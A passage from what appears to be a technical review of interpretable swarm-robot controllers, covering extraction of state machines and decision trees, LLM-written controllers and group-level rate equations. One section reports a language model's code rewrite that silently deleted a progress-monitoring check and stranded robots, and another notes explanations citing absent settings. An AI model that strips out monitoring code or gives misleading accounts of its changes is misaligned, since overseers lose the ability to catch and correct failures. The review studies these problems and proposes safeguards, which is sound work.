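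The genetic algorithm can also replace the rules themselves. The robot is then no longer limited to a list of conditions and actions made before deployment, although it still cannot use a sensor or an action that the designers left out.

In a swarm, robots that start with identical XCS populations would also end up with different ones, because each robot updates its rules from its own experience. The predicted rewards depend on the group the robots learned in. For example, "spin right" might earn 60 when most obstacles are walls and much less among many other robots.

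An engineer can avoid these problems by switching off learning before deployment, then compacting the rules and testing the result. The printout will match the program on the robots, but the robots can no longer learn to work around damage. If they have to keep learning, they could save their rules and values at regular intervals, so that an investigator could at least reconstruct the vote behind a particular action.

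## Extracting state machines and decision trees from neural controllers

An engineer who already has a neural network that works well may not want to start again with rules or trees. They can instead translate the network into a form that people can read. The translation also has to match what the network does.

### Taking networks apart by hand

In the early 1990s, researchers at the University of Sussex tried to understand evolved networks without translating them. In *Analysis of Evolved Sensory-Motor Controllers*, Cliff, Husbands and Harvey (1992) evolved networks for a simulated robot in a circular arena with black walls and a white floor and ceiling. The robot had two light sensors, and evolution also determined where they pointed. The robot scored higher the closer it stayed to the center. The researchers ran eight separate populations and analyzed the best controller from each of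 the two most successful.

They viewed the networks as dynamical systems, in which sensor readings push the activity from one pattern into another, rather than as programs that process symbols. Because the equations were too awkward to solve, they studied the networks much as biologists study animal nervous systems. They deleted units with no outgoing connections, recorded the activity of the rest while the robot moved, and then deleted any that stayed inactive. They also switched off the random noise inside the units, which a biologist can't do with an animal.

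One of the first network's 15 units turned out to work as a switch. While the sensors receive a lot of light, this unit blocks another that makes the robot spin, so the robot drives in a curve. At the center, the sensors pick up more of the dark walls and less light, so the block ends and the robot spins on the spot. The switch had started out as the input for a touch sensor, so its original label would have misled a reader.

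The second robot also drove to the center and stayed there, moving in tight circles. But it drove backward, used only one of its two light sensors and relied on a different mechanism. Someone who only watched the two robots would describe them in almost the same way. Similarly, a method that copies a network's behavior could produce similar translations of two very different networks.

Even a correct account of the mechanism was not enough to predict behavior in other surroundings. Both controllers depend on the ratio of wall height to floor width, which determines how bright the center looks.

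### From a recurrent network to a state machine

Many newer controllers are recurrent networks, which carry a list of numbers from one time step to the next as memory. *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* (Marzouk and de la Higuera, 2020) traces attempts to extract state machines from such networks back to the early 1990s. Most early methods clustered similar memory values and treated each cluster as a state. The networks in that work recognized strings of symbols and did not control anything.

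Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, developed a method for controllers:

1. Train a recurrent network and run it, recording its memory and the features it computes from each observation.
2. Train two small networks to compress these numbers into codes whose entries are all −1, 0 or 1, and to reconstruct the original numbers from the codes.
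3. Insert the small networks into the original one, so that its memory and observations pass through the codes. If performance drops, train the combined network to match the original's action probabilities.
4. Run the combined network and record every transition from one memory code to the next, with the observation code and the action.
5. Merge memory codes that lead to the same actions.

The result is a Moore machine, a state machine in which each state has one fixed action. Suppose that a recurrent network controls the light-seeking robot and that the recording contains four memory codes (the example is made up):

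| Memory code | Action | Next code if the way is clear | Next code if an obstacle is near |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | steer toward the light | A | B |
| B | spin right | C | B |
| C | spin right | D | B |
| D | steer toward the light | D | never recorded |

B and C have the same action, but they have to stay separate because when the way becomes clear, the robot spins for one more step after B and steers toward the light after C. A and D can merge because they have the same action and nothing in the recording distinguishes them. The smaller machine therefore contains an untested prediction that a robot in D will spin if it meets an obstacle.

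Koul and colleagues first tested the method on tasks for which they knew the correct machine. In one, the network had to accept strings with an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s, which takes four states. With 16 entries per memory code, they recorded 316 states, which merged into four. With 8 entries, the network with codes was still right 96% of the time, but its machine had 115 states even after merging, too many for most people to read.

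They then extracted machines from networks that played six Atari games. They tried four combinations of code sizes for each game. The table gives the best-scoring machine, or the smallest one where several tied:

| Game | Network's score | Machine's score | States before merging | States after merging | Observation codes after merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 21 | 373 | 3 | 10 |
| Freeway | 21 | 21 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
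| Bowling | 60 | 60 | 26 | 24 | 1 |
| Boxing | 100 | 100 | 1,173 | 13 | 79 |
| Breakout | 773 | 423 | 1,898 | 8 | 30 |
| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 1,430 | 1,931 | 6 | 27 |

The lower scores in Breakout and Space Invaders came from rare situations that the codes reproduced poorly. In Breakout, for example, the player has to press the fire button after clearing the first board. The network with codes did not press it, and the game timed out.

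Some of the machines revealed facts that are hard to see by watching the games. The Bowling machine has only one observation code, so it plays a fixed sequence of moves whatever is on the screen. In the Pong machine, each observation leads to the same state regardless of the previous state, so Koul and colleagues concluded that the network reacts to the screen and does not need its memory.

### What merging hides

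In the made-up example, A might mean that the robot has not met an obstacle yet and D that it has just avoided one. Merging them removes this distinction because the recorded actions don't depend on it. Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2021) argue in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* that such merging makes small machines hard to interpret. They show four Pong screens that look quite different to a person but lead to the same state in the merged machine.

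To fix this, they keep the large machine and simplify only the diagram. They replace a chain of states that always follow one another with a single arrow, unroll loops that run a fixed number of times, and combine parallel arrows between the same two states. This leaves the decision points, where the next state depends on the observation. One Bowling machine had 630 states but only 5 decision points.

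Danesh and colleagues also tested whether these decisions mattered by removing the branches at each decision point one at a time, starting with the least used. They kept each change that did not reduce the score by more than a set amount. In all seven Atari games they studied, they could remove every decision point without lowering the score. In one Pong machine, the only decision depended on a tiny difference in the ball's starting position between odd and even rounds, and one branch worked equally well for both.

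This result and the earlier account of Pong can both describe the same play, though they seem to contradict each other. The small machine suggests a player that reacts to the screen without using memory, while the large one suggests a player that follows a fixed sequence without using the screen. Because this version of the game is deterministic, either the current picture or the number of steps since the start is enough to identify the moment in the game.

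Merging can even create decisions that the large machine doesn't contain. One of the Pong machines had 383 states, 369 observation codes and no decision points. After merging, it had three states, all decision points. A likely reason is that a game that always repeats itself fills only a few hundred of the 141,327 cells in the original machine's transition table. The standard merging procedure, published in 1959, allows for gaps in the table, so it can combine states unless the recording rules it out.

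Robots in a swarm rarely meet the same sequence of sensor readings twice, so the noisier control tasks in the same study are more relevant to them. In the task of balancing a pole on a cart, removing unneeded branches left a four-state machine with two decision points. It pushes the cart left until the pole's speed passes a threshold, then pushes right.

Machines for landing a simulated spacecraft were much harder to simplify. One had 1,389 states and 249 decision points, and removing branches still left 230 decision points. Full merging reduced the machine to 19 states, but its score fell from 205 to 147. Since merging preserves the recorded transitions, the loss probably comes from situations missing from the recording. Danesh and colleagues also report that when they made the Atari games more random, their method often produced machines too large to analyze easily.

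### From a network to a decision tree

A decision tree asks a series of questions such as "is P > 0.5?", and each answer leads to another question or to an action. It has no memory and, unlike a behavior tree, no success or failure signals. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced VIPER, which trains a decision tree to imitate a network:

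1. Run the network and record the situations it meets and the actions it takes.
2. Draw a sample from the record, favoring situations in which a bad choice is costly.
3. Train a decision tree on the sample.
4. Run the tree and add the situations it reaches to the record, along with the action the network would take in each.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times and keep the best tree.

Step 4 matters because a tree's mistakes may lead the robot into situations that the network never reaches, for which the tree would otherwise have no training examples.

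The weight in step 2 is the difference between the value of a situation and the value of the worst action in it:

```
weight(s) = V(s) − lowest Q(s, a) over all actions a
```

V(s) is the expected total reward when the network controls the robot from situation s onward. Q(s, a) is the expected total reward if the robot takes action a first and the network controls it afterward. Suppose the light-seeking robot has an expected reward of 50 both on open floor and close to a wall. If the worst action lowers this to 48 on open floor and to 10 near the wall, the weights are the differences, 2 and 40, so the situation near the wall is 20 times as likely to appear in the training sample.

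Bastani and colleagues prove that fidelity, the share of decisions on which an extracted controller agrees with the network, can favor the wrong imitator when used alone. Their example resembles a corridor, with the best prize behind a side exit near the left end and a slightly smaller prize at the right end. The network walks left and takes the side exit. Suppose a run lasts 99 steps and the best prize is worth 99. An imitator that always walks left disagrees with the network on only one step, so its fidelity is about 99%, but it walks past the exit and gets nothing. One that always walks right wins more than 98, even though it agrees with the network on only one step and has a fidelity of about 1%.

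The weighting also made the trees smaller. In a version of Pong where the controller gets positions and speeds as numbers, VIPER needed 769 nodes for a perfect score, while a similar method without the weighting needed 7,967. A three-node tree was enough to keep a pole upright on a moving cart. The tree for a simulated running animal, however, had 9,757 nodes and scored slightly below the network.

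People can follow one path through a large tree to explain a single action. But according to *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), they can't simulate a deep tree because they can't do its computations themselves. A smaller tree may not approximate the network well, and methods like VIPER give poor results when that happens, according to *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021).

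An extracted tree can also have flaws that the network lacks. In a simplified version of Pong, a 31-node tree played perfectly in 50 test games. An automatic checker then found that if the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle could move back and forth and miss it. The network did not fail in this case, though it may have had other flaws that nobody could check for. Bastani and colleagues looked at the tree, found the region where it chose a bad action, and repaired the tree by adding one question at the top.

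### Trees for a team

VIPER treats everything outside the controller as a fixed environment, which is a problem when other agents' networks will also be replaced by trees. In *MAVIPER*, Milani, Zhang and colleagues (2022) compared two ways of dealing with this. IVIPER extracts a tree for each agent separately, while the other agents keep their networks. MAVIPER grows all the trees together, one level at a time. It predicts what the teammates' finished trees will do and drops training examples in which too few trees would choose the right action.

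In one test game, two defenders had to cover two targets, only one of which was real. The defenders knew which one, but their opponent did not. With trees at most four levels deep, defenders trained by MAVIPER had an average success rate of about 77% against a range of opponents, compared with 33% for IVIPER.

Milani and colleagues found a possible reason by checking which readings the trees used. Both IVIPER defenders mostly used the position of the real target, whereas each MAVIPER defender usually concentrated on a different target. A person who read only one IVIPER tree would have found a sensible rule for protecting the real target, and would have needed to compare both trees to see the failure.

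MAVIPER also did better than IVIPER when three agents had to spread out over three targets without colliding. With MAVIPER, the team kept at least 75% of its performance in all three games when only one agent switched to a tree of up to six levels. These teams are small, and each agent has its own tree. Robots in a swarm with identical controllers would all share one tree, leaving no others to compare.

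### What a fidelity score means for a swarm

Marzouk and de la Higuera proved that no general procedure can determine whether a finite-state machine exactly matches a recurrent network of a common type that assigns probabilities to strings. With unlimited precision, such a network can simulate any computer program. Real computers use limited precision, so the number of possible memory settings is finite but enormous. The Atari networks have 32 memory units, which at 32 bits each would allow 2¹⁰²⁴ settings. In practice, engineers have to estimate fidelity from a sample of decisions.

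A high estimate can still mean frequent disagreement in a swarm. Suppose an extracted controller agrees with the network on 99.9% of decisions, and each robot makes 100 decisions. If disagreements are independent, the chance that 20 robots match the network throughout is 0.999 multiplied by itself 2,000 times:

| Robots | Decisions | Runs without a single disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 90.5% |
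| 5 | 500 | 60.6% |
| 20 | 2,000 | 13.5% |
| 50 | 5,000 | 0.7% |

At ten decisions per second, these runs last only ten seconds. In a two-minute run, 20 robots would make 24,000 decisions, about 24 of which would differ from the network's. For 95% of the ten-second runs to match throughout, the extracted controller could differ from the network in only about one in 39,000 decisions.

Disagreements are unlikely to be independent, though, because all the robots share the same tree, which makes the same mistake every time it gets the same readings. Mistakes therefore tend to cluster. More runs than the table suggests may have none, but many robots may go wrong at once if the swarm gets into a situation that the tree handles badly.

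Whether a mistake matters depends on how the other robots respond. In the leafcutter-ant task, if a robot fails to push an item down the slope, the cache runs out sooner and another robot climbs the slope to push more down, so the group largely corrects the mistake.

In the state machine that gathers robots on a black patch, one robot's mistake can spread to others. If a stationary robot has five neighbors in range and one of them wrongly drives away, the robot's average stopping time drops from about 15 seconds to less than 6. When it leaves, its own neighbors' average stopping times drop too. Two extracted controllers with the same fidelity could therefore have very different effects on a swarm, and an engineer can detect the difference only by comparing the results of whole groups.

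In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022) stress that a state machine extracted from an agent's network describes how the agent acts but not how the network works internally. They add that a controller trained by imitation may fail in situations missing from its training examples. In a swarm, doubling the number of robots could create such situations.

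The extracted controller can replace the network on the robots. People then read the same program that the robots run, and its fidelity to the network matters less than how well it performs. MAVIPER's trees are meant to be used this way.

### Rules from a video of the whole swarm

Extraction can also start from a swarm's behavior, without access to the controller. *Automatic Extraction of Understandable Controllers from Video Observations of Swarm behaviors* (Alharthi, Abdallah and Hauert, 2022) describes a method that needs only the paths of the agents in a video. It calculates eight measures of the swarm's movement, including the position of its center, its spread and the average distance between nearest neighbors. Genetic programming then searches for a behavior tree that gives similar values when every agent in a simulated swarm runs it.

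Each tree was a sequence of three actions from a list of nine. Four of the actions moved an agent in a fixed diagonal direction, such as southeast. The others were moving at random, toward neighbors, away from neighbors, or toward the nearest agent, and avoiding collisions. Alharthi and colleagues generated 100 random trees, simulated 20 agents running each one for 100 seconds, and applied the extraction method to the agents' paths. It recovered 75 of the trees exactly. For another 18, the extracted tree was at least 50% similar to the original, by a measure that compares the text of the two trees.

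Three choices from nine actions give at most 729 possible trees, and the search tested up to 1,500 candidates per video, so it could have tried nearly all of them. The 25 failures are therefore probably due more to the eight measures, which may not separate trees that produce similar movement, than to the search. The test was also easier than analyzing a video of birds would be, because the paths came from simulation and the correct tree was always among the candidates.

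*Turing Learning* avoids choosing such measures by evolving models of the agents' behavior together with classifiers that distinguish the models' movements from the agents'. A model scores well if the classifiers mistake its movements for real ones. The method was more accurate than one based on fixed measures in two studies with simulated swarms, and it also worked on swarms of physical robots. In *Ghost swarms* (2025), the Bristol team behind the video method later tried to learn a swarm's rules from changes in its environment alone.

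Better measures would not remove every ambiguity, because two controllers can produce the same movement in one swarm and different movement in another. The simulations by Alharthi and colleagues had 20 agents, each with a sensing range of 50 cm, on an 8 by 8 meter floor. If the agents were evenly scattered, each would have another in range only about a fifth of the time, and usually just one. "Move toward neighbors" and "move toward the nearest agent" are the same instruction when only one agent is in range. With 200 agents on the same floor, the first might pull them into large groups and the second into many small ones. An extracted tree with the wrong one of these actions could reproduce the video closely and still mislead a reader about how a larger swarm would behave.

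## Controllers written by language models

A large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text and code, can write a controller from a description of the task in ordinary words. Search algorithms need a scoring formula, and extraction methods need a trained network or a recording of behavior. Controllers written by a language model usually have meaningful names and comments, which evolved trees lack, so they look much more like an engineer's work.

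### From a request to a running program

Most systems follow some version of these steps:

1. A person describes the task, for example "gather on the black patch".
2. The system adds a list of functions that the robots can perform.
3. The model writes a program or a behavior tree that uses these functions.
4. Ordinary software checks the syntax and rejects any function that is not on the list. Some systems also screen the request or the program for safety.
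5. The program runs in simulation.
6. The model revises the program in response to error messages, or to comments from a person or another model.

For the 60 cm black patch, a model might write this tree (the example is made up, including the comments after the # signs):

```
selector
 ├─ sequence                     # join the group
 │    ├─ is the floor black?
 │    └─ stop
 └─ explore                      # look for the black patch
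```

The tree would pass step 4, and it makes a robot look for the patch and stop there. But every robot stops as soon as it detects black floor, so the robots form a ring around the edge and the middle stays empty. An e-puck is about 7 cm wide, so the patch could hold about 50, but the ring has room for only about 30. In a simulation with 10 robots, all could reach the patch, but with 40, about 10 would be unable to reach it. The comment "join the group" makes this harder to notice, because it describes a purpose but the tree never checks for other robots.

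*LLM2Swarm* (Strobel, Dorigo and Fritz, 2024) proposed three checks for swarm controllers written by language models. First, the simulator returns syntax errors to the model. Then a person watches the simulated swarm and tells the model how its behavior differs from what they wanted. Finally, the model checks the code for security weaknesses and malicious instructions. In a demonstration, GPT-4o wrote a correct controller that made simulated robots gather in the center of an arena and spread out again after 150 time steps. The paper gives no success rates.

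### Trees that pass the checks but fail the task

*CommandSwarm* (Majeed and Majid, 2026) turns spoken or typed commands into behavior trees. It translates each command into English, rejects it if a classifier considers it unsafe, and has a language model write the tree. A parser accepts the tree only if its format is correct and every node is on the permitted list. Majeed and Majid trained Falcon3, an open model with 10 billion parameters, on 2,063 artificial pairs of commands and trees. On 50 new commands, this training raised the share of its trees that the parser accepted from 0% to 72%, or from 94% to 98% when the prompt included two worked examples.

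The researchers did not measure how often the accepted trees accomplished the task, and they stress that acceptance does not show this. Some of the permitted actions are coordination behaviors written by people, so a tree can name a group behavior without showing how it comes about. The parser also rejects any answer that includes an explanation alongside the tree, so a reviewer receives only the tree.

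In *MinionsLLM*, Garcia Rincon and Ferrante (2025) did test whether valid trees work. They used number lists and a grammar, as in GESwarm, to generate empty tree structures. They then had an OpenAI model invent a task to suit each structure and fill in the conditions and actions. They trained small Gemma 3 models on the results and tested them on simulated robots that collect useful parts and scrap. Every tree from the largest model was valid. When the task was to clear away scrap, the robots always picked some up but never dropped any in the waste area, a step that no model of any size solved.

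Better information about the robot can narrow the gap between valid and working trees. In *Contract-Grounded Behavior Tree Synthesis via Coding Agent*, Salfity, Anderson and Pryor (2026) used Claude Code, a coding agent that lets a language model call tools and work in several steps. Before writing a tree, the agent retrieves a "contract" from the robot's software, listing the robot's skills, the type of each parameter and the permitted kinds of inner node. The contract can also include templates for common patterns, such as searching one place and then another. The software checks each tree against the contract and returns any errors to the agent, which can try again up to five times.

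Salfity and colleagues tested single robots, mainly on simulated household tasks such as "Search pantry, then fridge for bread." The first column of percentages shows how often the first tree was valid:

| Study and model | Valid at first attempt | Task completed |
|---|---|---|
| Garcia Rincon and Ferrante, largest Gemma 3, clearing scrap | 100% | 0% |
| Salfity and colleagues, Gemma 4 without templates | 85% | 50% |
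| Salfity and colleagues, Gemma 4 with templates | 90% | 83% |
| Salfity and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with templates | 100% | 97% |

The figures from Salfity and colleagues cover 60 tasks, of which Gemma failed 30 without templates. In 5 of these failures it never produced a valid tree, in 22 the tree stopped with an error, and in 3 the tree ran to the end without reaching the goal. The hardest tasks involved searching several places for an object and then putting it somewhere. Gemma completed none of these without templates and 58% with them.

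The researchers also made ten requests that the robot could not carry out. The agent refused only five to seven of them, depending on the model and the robot. When asked to call the elevator, for example, it might write a tree that made the robot drive to the elevator and wait. Such a tree satisfies the contract, but a person who compared it with the request would quickly see that it does not do what was asked. Salfity and colleagues leave human inspection and plain-language summaries of the trees to future work.

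This kind of contract describes what one robot can do. It includes neither the number of robots nor the size of the patch, so the tree that produces a ring would satisfy it.

### Code for whole groups

In *GenSwarm*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested code written by language models on groups of robots. Their system first turns the user's request into constraints, such as a minimum distance between robots. It then plans a set of Python functions and writes the simplest ones first. A language model reviews each function against the constraints, and ordinary software checks the code. After a simulation, a model that can process video judges the result and suggests changes. Writing the code for one task takes about six minutes.

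GenSwarm, using OpenAI's o1-mini, went through this process 100 times for each of ten tasks, including gathering, flocking and surrounding a moving target, and its programs succeeded in 81% of trials. With GPT-4o, it succeeded in 74% of trials on six of the tasks, compared with 40% for Code-as-Policy, a method for programming robots, and 31% for MetaGPT, a general system for writing software. Ji and colleagues excluded the other two methods' programs that did not run, so the real difference is probably larger. Both OpenAI models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

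The tests for success were fairly loose, however. A program passed the gathering test if every robot ended up less than a meter from its nearest neighbor, so ten robots scattered across the arena in five pairs would pass. Robots standing still in a tight crowd would pass the flocking test, even though their instructions were to move together and stay at least half a meter apart. Ji and colleagues do not report how often such cases occurred.

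They describe their programs as "white-box" and interpretable but report no test with readers. In the program for surrounding a target, a function on a central computer gives each robot its own angle on a circle, and each robot then steers toward its assigned place. A reader can tell from this code that the group is meant to form a circle. Most of the controllers in earlier sections have no such central plan.

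*Auto-HSI* (Nazzari, Cerisara et al., 2026) also uses central control. An operator demonstrates hand gestures and describes what the robots should do in response, and a language model writes state machines that link the two. To compare these with human designs, the researchers wrote 15 state machines by hand and had three models write 18 versions of each from descriptions. The generated machines behaved similarly enough to the handwritten ones in 91.4% of the 270 trials. This fell to 68.75% when the robots had to form a new shape and the description was not very detailed. The comparison used the positions the machines assigned to the robots, so it did not test whether the robots would get in each other's way.

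Three operators then used the system to control 50 simulated e-pucks and completed every task, such as pushing a ball into a goal or squeezing through narrow gaps. The operators did not need to read the state machines, and the prompt forbids the model from asking users for feedback on the code. In a demonstration, an operator watching the robots noticed that two gestures had the same effect and asked for a correction. The model changed one line, and the exchange took 25 seconds.

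None of these studies compares model-written code with evolved code on the same swarm task. *Code Evolution for Control* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches by using a language model within an evolutionary search for control programs. Guo, Li and colleagues call the resulting code interpretable. But a score based on a robot's behavior doesn't depend on names or comments, so such a search could keep a program that performs well but has misleading comments.

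### Models that make decisions during operation

The systems above use the language model only before the controller runs. Other systems consult a model while the robots are operating, so the model is part of the controller, and nobody can read it as a program. LLM2Swarm also has a mode in which each simulated robot consults its own model and exchanges messages with the others in plain English. When Strobel and colleagues disabled the robots' wheels, the robots reported that their coordinates had stopped changing and suggested a fault. People can read the messages but can't use them to predict what the robots will do.

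*LLM-Foraging* (Li, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2026) gives the model a smaller role. Simulated robots collect items using an existing state machine, and OpenAI's gpt-5-mini chooses what a robot does next after it delivers an item, after it returns with nothing, and when it has searched for a minute without success. A robot that has just delivered an item can go back to where it found that item, follow a virtual trail or search somewhere new. If the model doesn't give a valid answer, the robot uses the original rule.

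The swarm collected more items than one with the original rules in 33 of 36 combinations of group size, arena size and item layout. On average, it collected 70% more. A genetic algorithm had tuned the original rules for only one of these combinations, so the comparison mainly shows that the language model coped better with new conditions. Li and colleagues estimate that tuning the rules for the others would have taken about 21,600 hours of simulated time.

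A reader of the original machine can calculate the probability of each choice from seven tuned numbers. In LLM-Foraging, the corresponding line amounts to a query to the language model, so the reader can list the two or three permitted actions but cannot work out which one the robot will take. *Interpretable Robot Control via Structured Behavior Trees and Large Language Models* (Chekam, Pastor-Martinez and colleagues, 2025) similarly uses GPT-4 to choose among ready-made parts of a behavior tree on single robots, with an accuracy of about 94%.

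Consulting a model also takes time. Each call in LLM-Foraging took 6.6 seconds on average, long enough for a robot at full speed to drive about 2 meters. This was acceptable because each robot made only about one call a minute. Flocking requires much more frequent decisions, and *LLM-Powered Swarms* (2025) reports that a flocking simulation run by a language model was about 300 times slower than one using the classic rules.

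### The robots that got left behind

In *Online automatic code generation for robot swarms*, Zhu, Dorigo and Heinrich (2025) had a language model rewrite a swarm's program during a mission. The robots then ran ordinary code that a person could read, unlike in LLM-Foraging. The simulated swarm of 25 ground robots and 9 flying robots had to move forward in a square formation past 15 obstacles, and it started without any code for avoiding them.

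The robots organized themselves into a temporary hierarchy with one leader. When the leader stopped making progress, it sent DeepSeek R1 a description of the robots and the mission, the positions of everything it could detect, and an open-ended request to find the problem and improve the code. The leader installed the new code as soon as it arrived, without human review, and passed it on to the other robots.

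The swarm completed the mission in 17 of 20 trials. In the other three, the new code had removed the leader's means of detecting when other robots were stuck, and some robots were left behind while the rest finished.

This could happen because the check for lack of progress was inside the function that the model rewrote. A simplified, made-up example shows how easy such a change is to miss:

```
before   drive forward in formation
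         if progress has stopped, add 1 to the timer
         if the timer passes its limit, ask for new code

after    steer away from nearby obstacles    # avoid collisions
         drive forward in formation          # continue the mission
```

Both comments in the new version are accurate, and the code fixes the problem described in the robots' request, so a reviewer who saw only that version would probably approve it. Software that compares the two versions would highlight the missing lines, and a reviewer who knew what the timer was for could then predict that stranded robots would get no help. Someone might therefore have foreseen this failure of the group by reading the code. For the ring around the black patch, there is no earlier version to compare.

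Zhu and colleagues suggest a stricter separation between code the model can change and code it can't. If the timer were in the protected part, the model could not delete it, and nobody would have to notice that it was missing.

The researchers argue that the hierarchy also made the task easier by letting a model write code for the group's behavior directly, instead of rules for a single robot.

### What comments and explanations add

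DeepSeek R1 began every reply with a description of the code. Zhu and colleagues do not report whether the descriptions in the three failed trials mentioned the removal. A true description can also be incomplete, since a summary of what the new code does would not necessarily mention what the old code did.

An explanation can also refer to things that are not in the input. Li and colleagues print one example of a robot's request and the model's answer. The answer was to return to the site of the last item, and one of the reasons it listed was that the robot "is set to use site fidelity", meaning to return to that site. The printed request contains no such setting, but it omits some of the information that the paper lists, so the full request may have included it. LLM-Foraging logs these explanations, but they don't affect what the robot does, so a wrong one would cause no visible error and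 an investigator could easily accept it.

The amount of code is another problem for reviewers. The largest AutoMoDe diagram has four states, whereas model-written code has no fixed limit. GenSwarm's plan for surrounding a target had six functions, and the reviewer also has to know what the robot's built-in functions do. If a program took six minutes to write and half an hour to check, the review would be the slowest step in the process. Each new request can also produce a different program. DeepSeek R1's replies contained several different ways for the swarm to get around the obstacles, so a reviewer would have had to study each one from scratch.

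A language model could do some of the reviewing, but there is little evidence about how well it would predict a swarm's behavior. No study in this section gave a model only a finished controller and scored its prediction of what the group would do. In the closest test, Strobel and colleagues showed GPT-4o a video of simulated robots moving at random and asked whether they were flocking successfully. It wrongly answered that they were, even though it could see the group move and didn't have to predict the movement from a controller. This was one informal trial with a 2024 model. In GenSwarm, having a model review a video raised the success rate only from 71% to 74%.

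### Relying on simulation instead

People may not need to read the code if contracts and simulations are good enough. Auto-HSI, for example, lets operators watch the robots in a simulator and ask for changes before using the controller, because the models did not always produce the right behavior. For an operator who can't program, this is more useful than seeing the code. Contracts are also better than people at some checks, since a parser always detects a function that is missing from the list.

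But simulations can miss rare failures. Suppose a program strands a robot in 5% of randomly generated arenas. The chance that 20 simulations all go well is 0.95^20, or about 36%. An engineer would need 59 simulations for a 95% chance of seeing the failure. Even then, the result applies only to arenas and group sizes like the simulated ones. For example, simulations with 10 robots would not reveal that the ring around the black patch has room for only about 30, however many were run.

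Reading a controller can help an engineer decide what to simulate. Someone who notices that the tree makes each robot stop as soon as it senses black floor has a reason to try it with 40 robots. A reviewer who sees that the timer is gone can trap one robot behind an obstacle in the simulator and check whether the others wait.

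## Deriving group-level equations from a robot's state machine

A simulation covers one group size in one arena, so an engineer who wants to compare 10, 20 and 40 robots has to simulate each group separately. A macroscopic model ignores where individual robots are and tracks only how many are in each state of the controller. The group size is a parameter, N, that the engineer can set to any value. Part of the model comes from the state diagram, and the rest comes from facts about the robots and the arena.

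### A cluster that needs enough robots

The robots in this made-up example gather wherever one of them is already waiting:

```
WALK   drive around, turn away from walls
         → WAIT   on meeting a waiting robot
WAIT   stand still with a light on
         → WALK   with probability 0.01 at each step
```

Someone has to start the cluster by switching on at least one robot in WAIT. At ten steps per second, a waiting robot leaves at a rate of b = 0.1 per second, so it waits for 10 seconds on average. Suppose that any given walking robot meets any given waiting robot at a rate of a = 0.02 per second. If W of the N robots are waiting, there are (N − W)·W pairs that could meet. Each arrow in the diagram then becomes one term of a rate equation:

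```
dW/dt = a·(N − W)·W − b·W
```

With 20 robots, 5 of them waiting, there are 75 such pairs. Robots stop at a rate of 1.5 per second and leave at 0.5 per second, so the cluster grows. With 15 waiting, there are again 75 pairs, but robots now also leave at 1.5 per second, so the cluster stays the same size.

In any group of more than five robots, the cluster settles when b/a = 5 robots are still walking. A waiting robot stays for 10 seconds, and each walking robot meets it 0.2 times on average in that time, so five walking robots provide one replacement. A group of 20 therefore ends up with 15 robots waiting, and a group of 8 with 3. In a group of 4, at most three robots are walking while another waits, so a waiting robot gets at most 0.6 replacements on average before it leaves, and the cluster shrinks until no robots are waiting.

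A reader of the controller can find the 0.01 that determines b, but not a or N. Lerman, Galstyan and Hogg, in *Mathematical Analysis of Multi-Agent Systems*, calculate an encounter rate for small robots looking for sticks in a round arena with a radius of 40 cm:

```
rate = speed × detection width / floor area
     = 8 cm/s × 14 cm / (π × 40² cm²)  ≈  0.02 per second
```

Each second, the robot sweeps a strip that covers about 2% of the floor. Doubling the arena's radius makes the floor four times as large, so if the clustering robots start with the same rate, a falls to 0.005 and b/a rises to 20. A group of 20 robots then forms no lasting cluster, although every robot still runs the same program.

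### Small groups and bad luck

The rate equation treats W as a smooth quantity that could be 3.7. In reality W is a whole number, and if all the waiting robots happen to leave before anyone joins them, the cluster is gone for good because there is nobody left to stop for. A Markov chain includes this possibility. It lists the possible situations and the rate of each move between them, and assumes that the next move depends only on the present situation:

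```
W → W + 1   at rate a·(N − W)·W
W → W − 1   at rate b·W
```

The chain gives a probability for every value of W. The master equation describes how these probabilities change:

```
dP(w)/dt =   a·(N − w + 1)·(w − 1)·P(w − 1)     a robot joins w − 1 others
           + b·(w + 1)·P(w + 1)                 one of w + 1 robots leaves
           − [a·(N − w)·w + b·w]·P(w)           the number changes from w
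```

Deriving the rate equation by averaging the master equation requires the mean-field approximation, which ignores differences between runs. Suppose each run has eight robots, with none waiting in half the runs and six waiting in the other half. The average is three waiting robots, so the rate equation gives 5 × 3 = 15 pairs. But the runs have either 0 or 12 pairs, an average of 6, so the equation overestimates how many robots are about to join.

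The chain also has a formula for the average time until a cluster that starts with one waiting robot disappears:

```
T = (1/b) · Σ  (1/k) · (a/b)^(k−1) · (N − 1)(N − 2)…(N − k + 1)
           k = 1 to N          (the last product is 1 when k = 1)
```

For eight robots, the sum is 1 + 0.7 + 0.56 + 0.42 + 0.27 + 0.13 + 0.05 + 0.01 = 3.14, and dividing it by b gives about 31 seconds.

| Robots | Waiting in the long run, by the rate equation | Average time until the cluster disappears, by the Markov chain |
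|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 14 seconds |
| 8 | 3 | 31 seconds |
| 12 | 7 | 3.3 minutes |
| 16 | 11 | 1.7 hours |
| 20 | 15 | 7.5 days |

With eight robots, the rate equation predicts a lasting cluster of three. But the real cluster would last only about 55 seconds on average if it started with three robots waiting, and 69 seconds if it started with all eight waiting.

The average for 20 robots combines two very different outcomes. About 27% of the clusters that start from one robot fail, usually within seconds, because that robot or the first few leave too soon. The others last about ten days on average, far longer than the robots' batteries. All five rows of the table describe the same controller, and only the number of robots determines whether there is a substantial cluster.

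Counting the robots in each state also keeps the chain small. *Autonomous Robotic Swarms* (2024) describes a cloakroom swarm whose robots each have six states. A model that tracked 20 such robots individually would have 6²⁰ combinations, about 3.7 quadrillion, but one that only counts the robots in each state has 53,130, which is few enough for software to check exhaustively.

### What to read and what to measure

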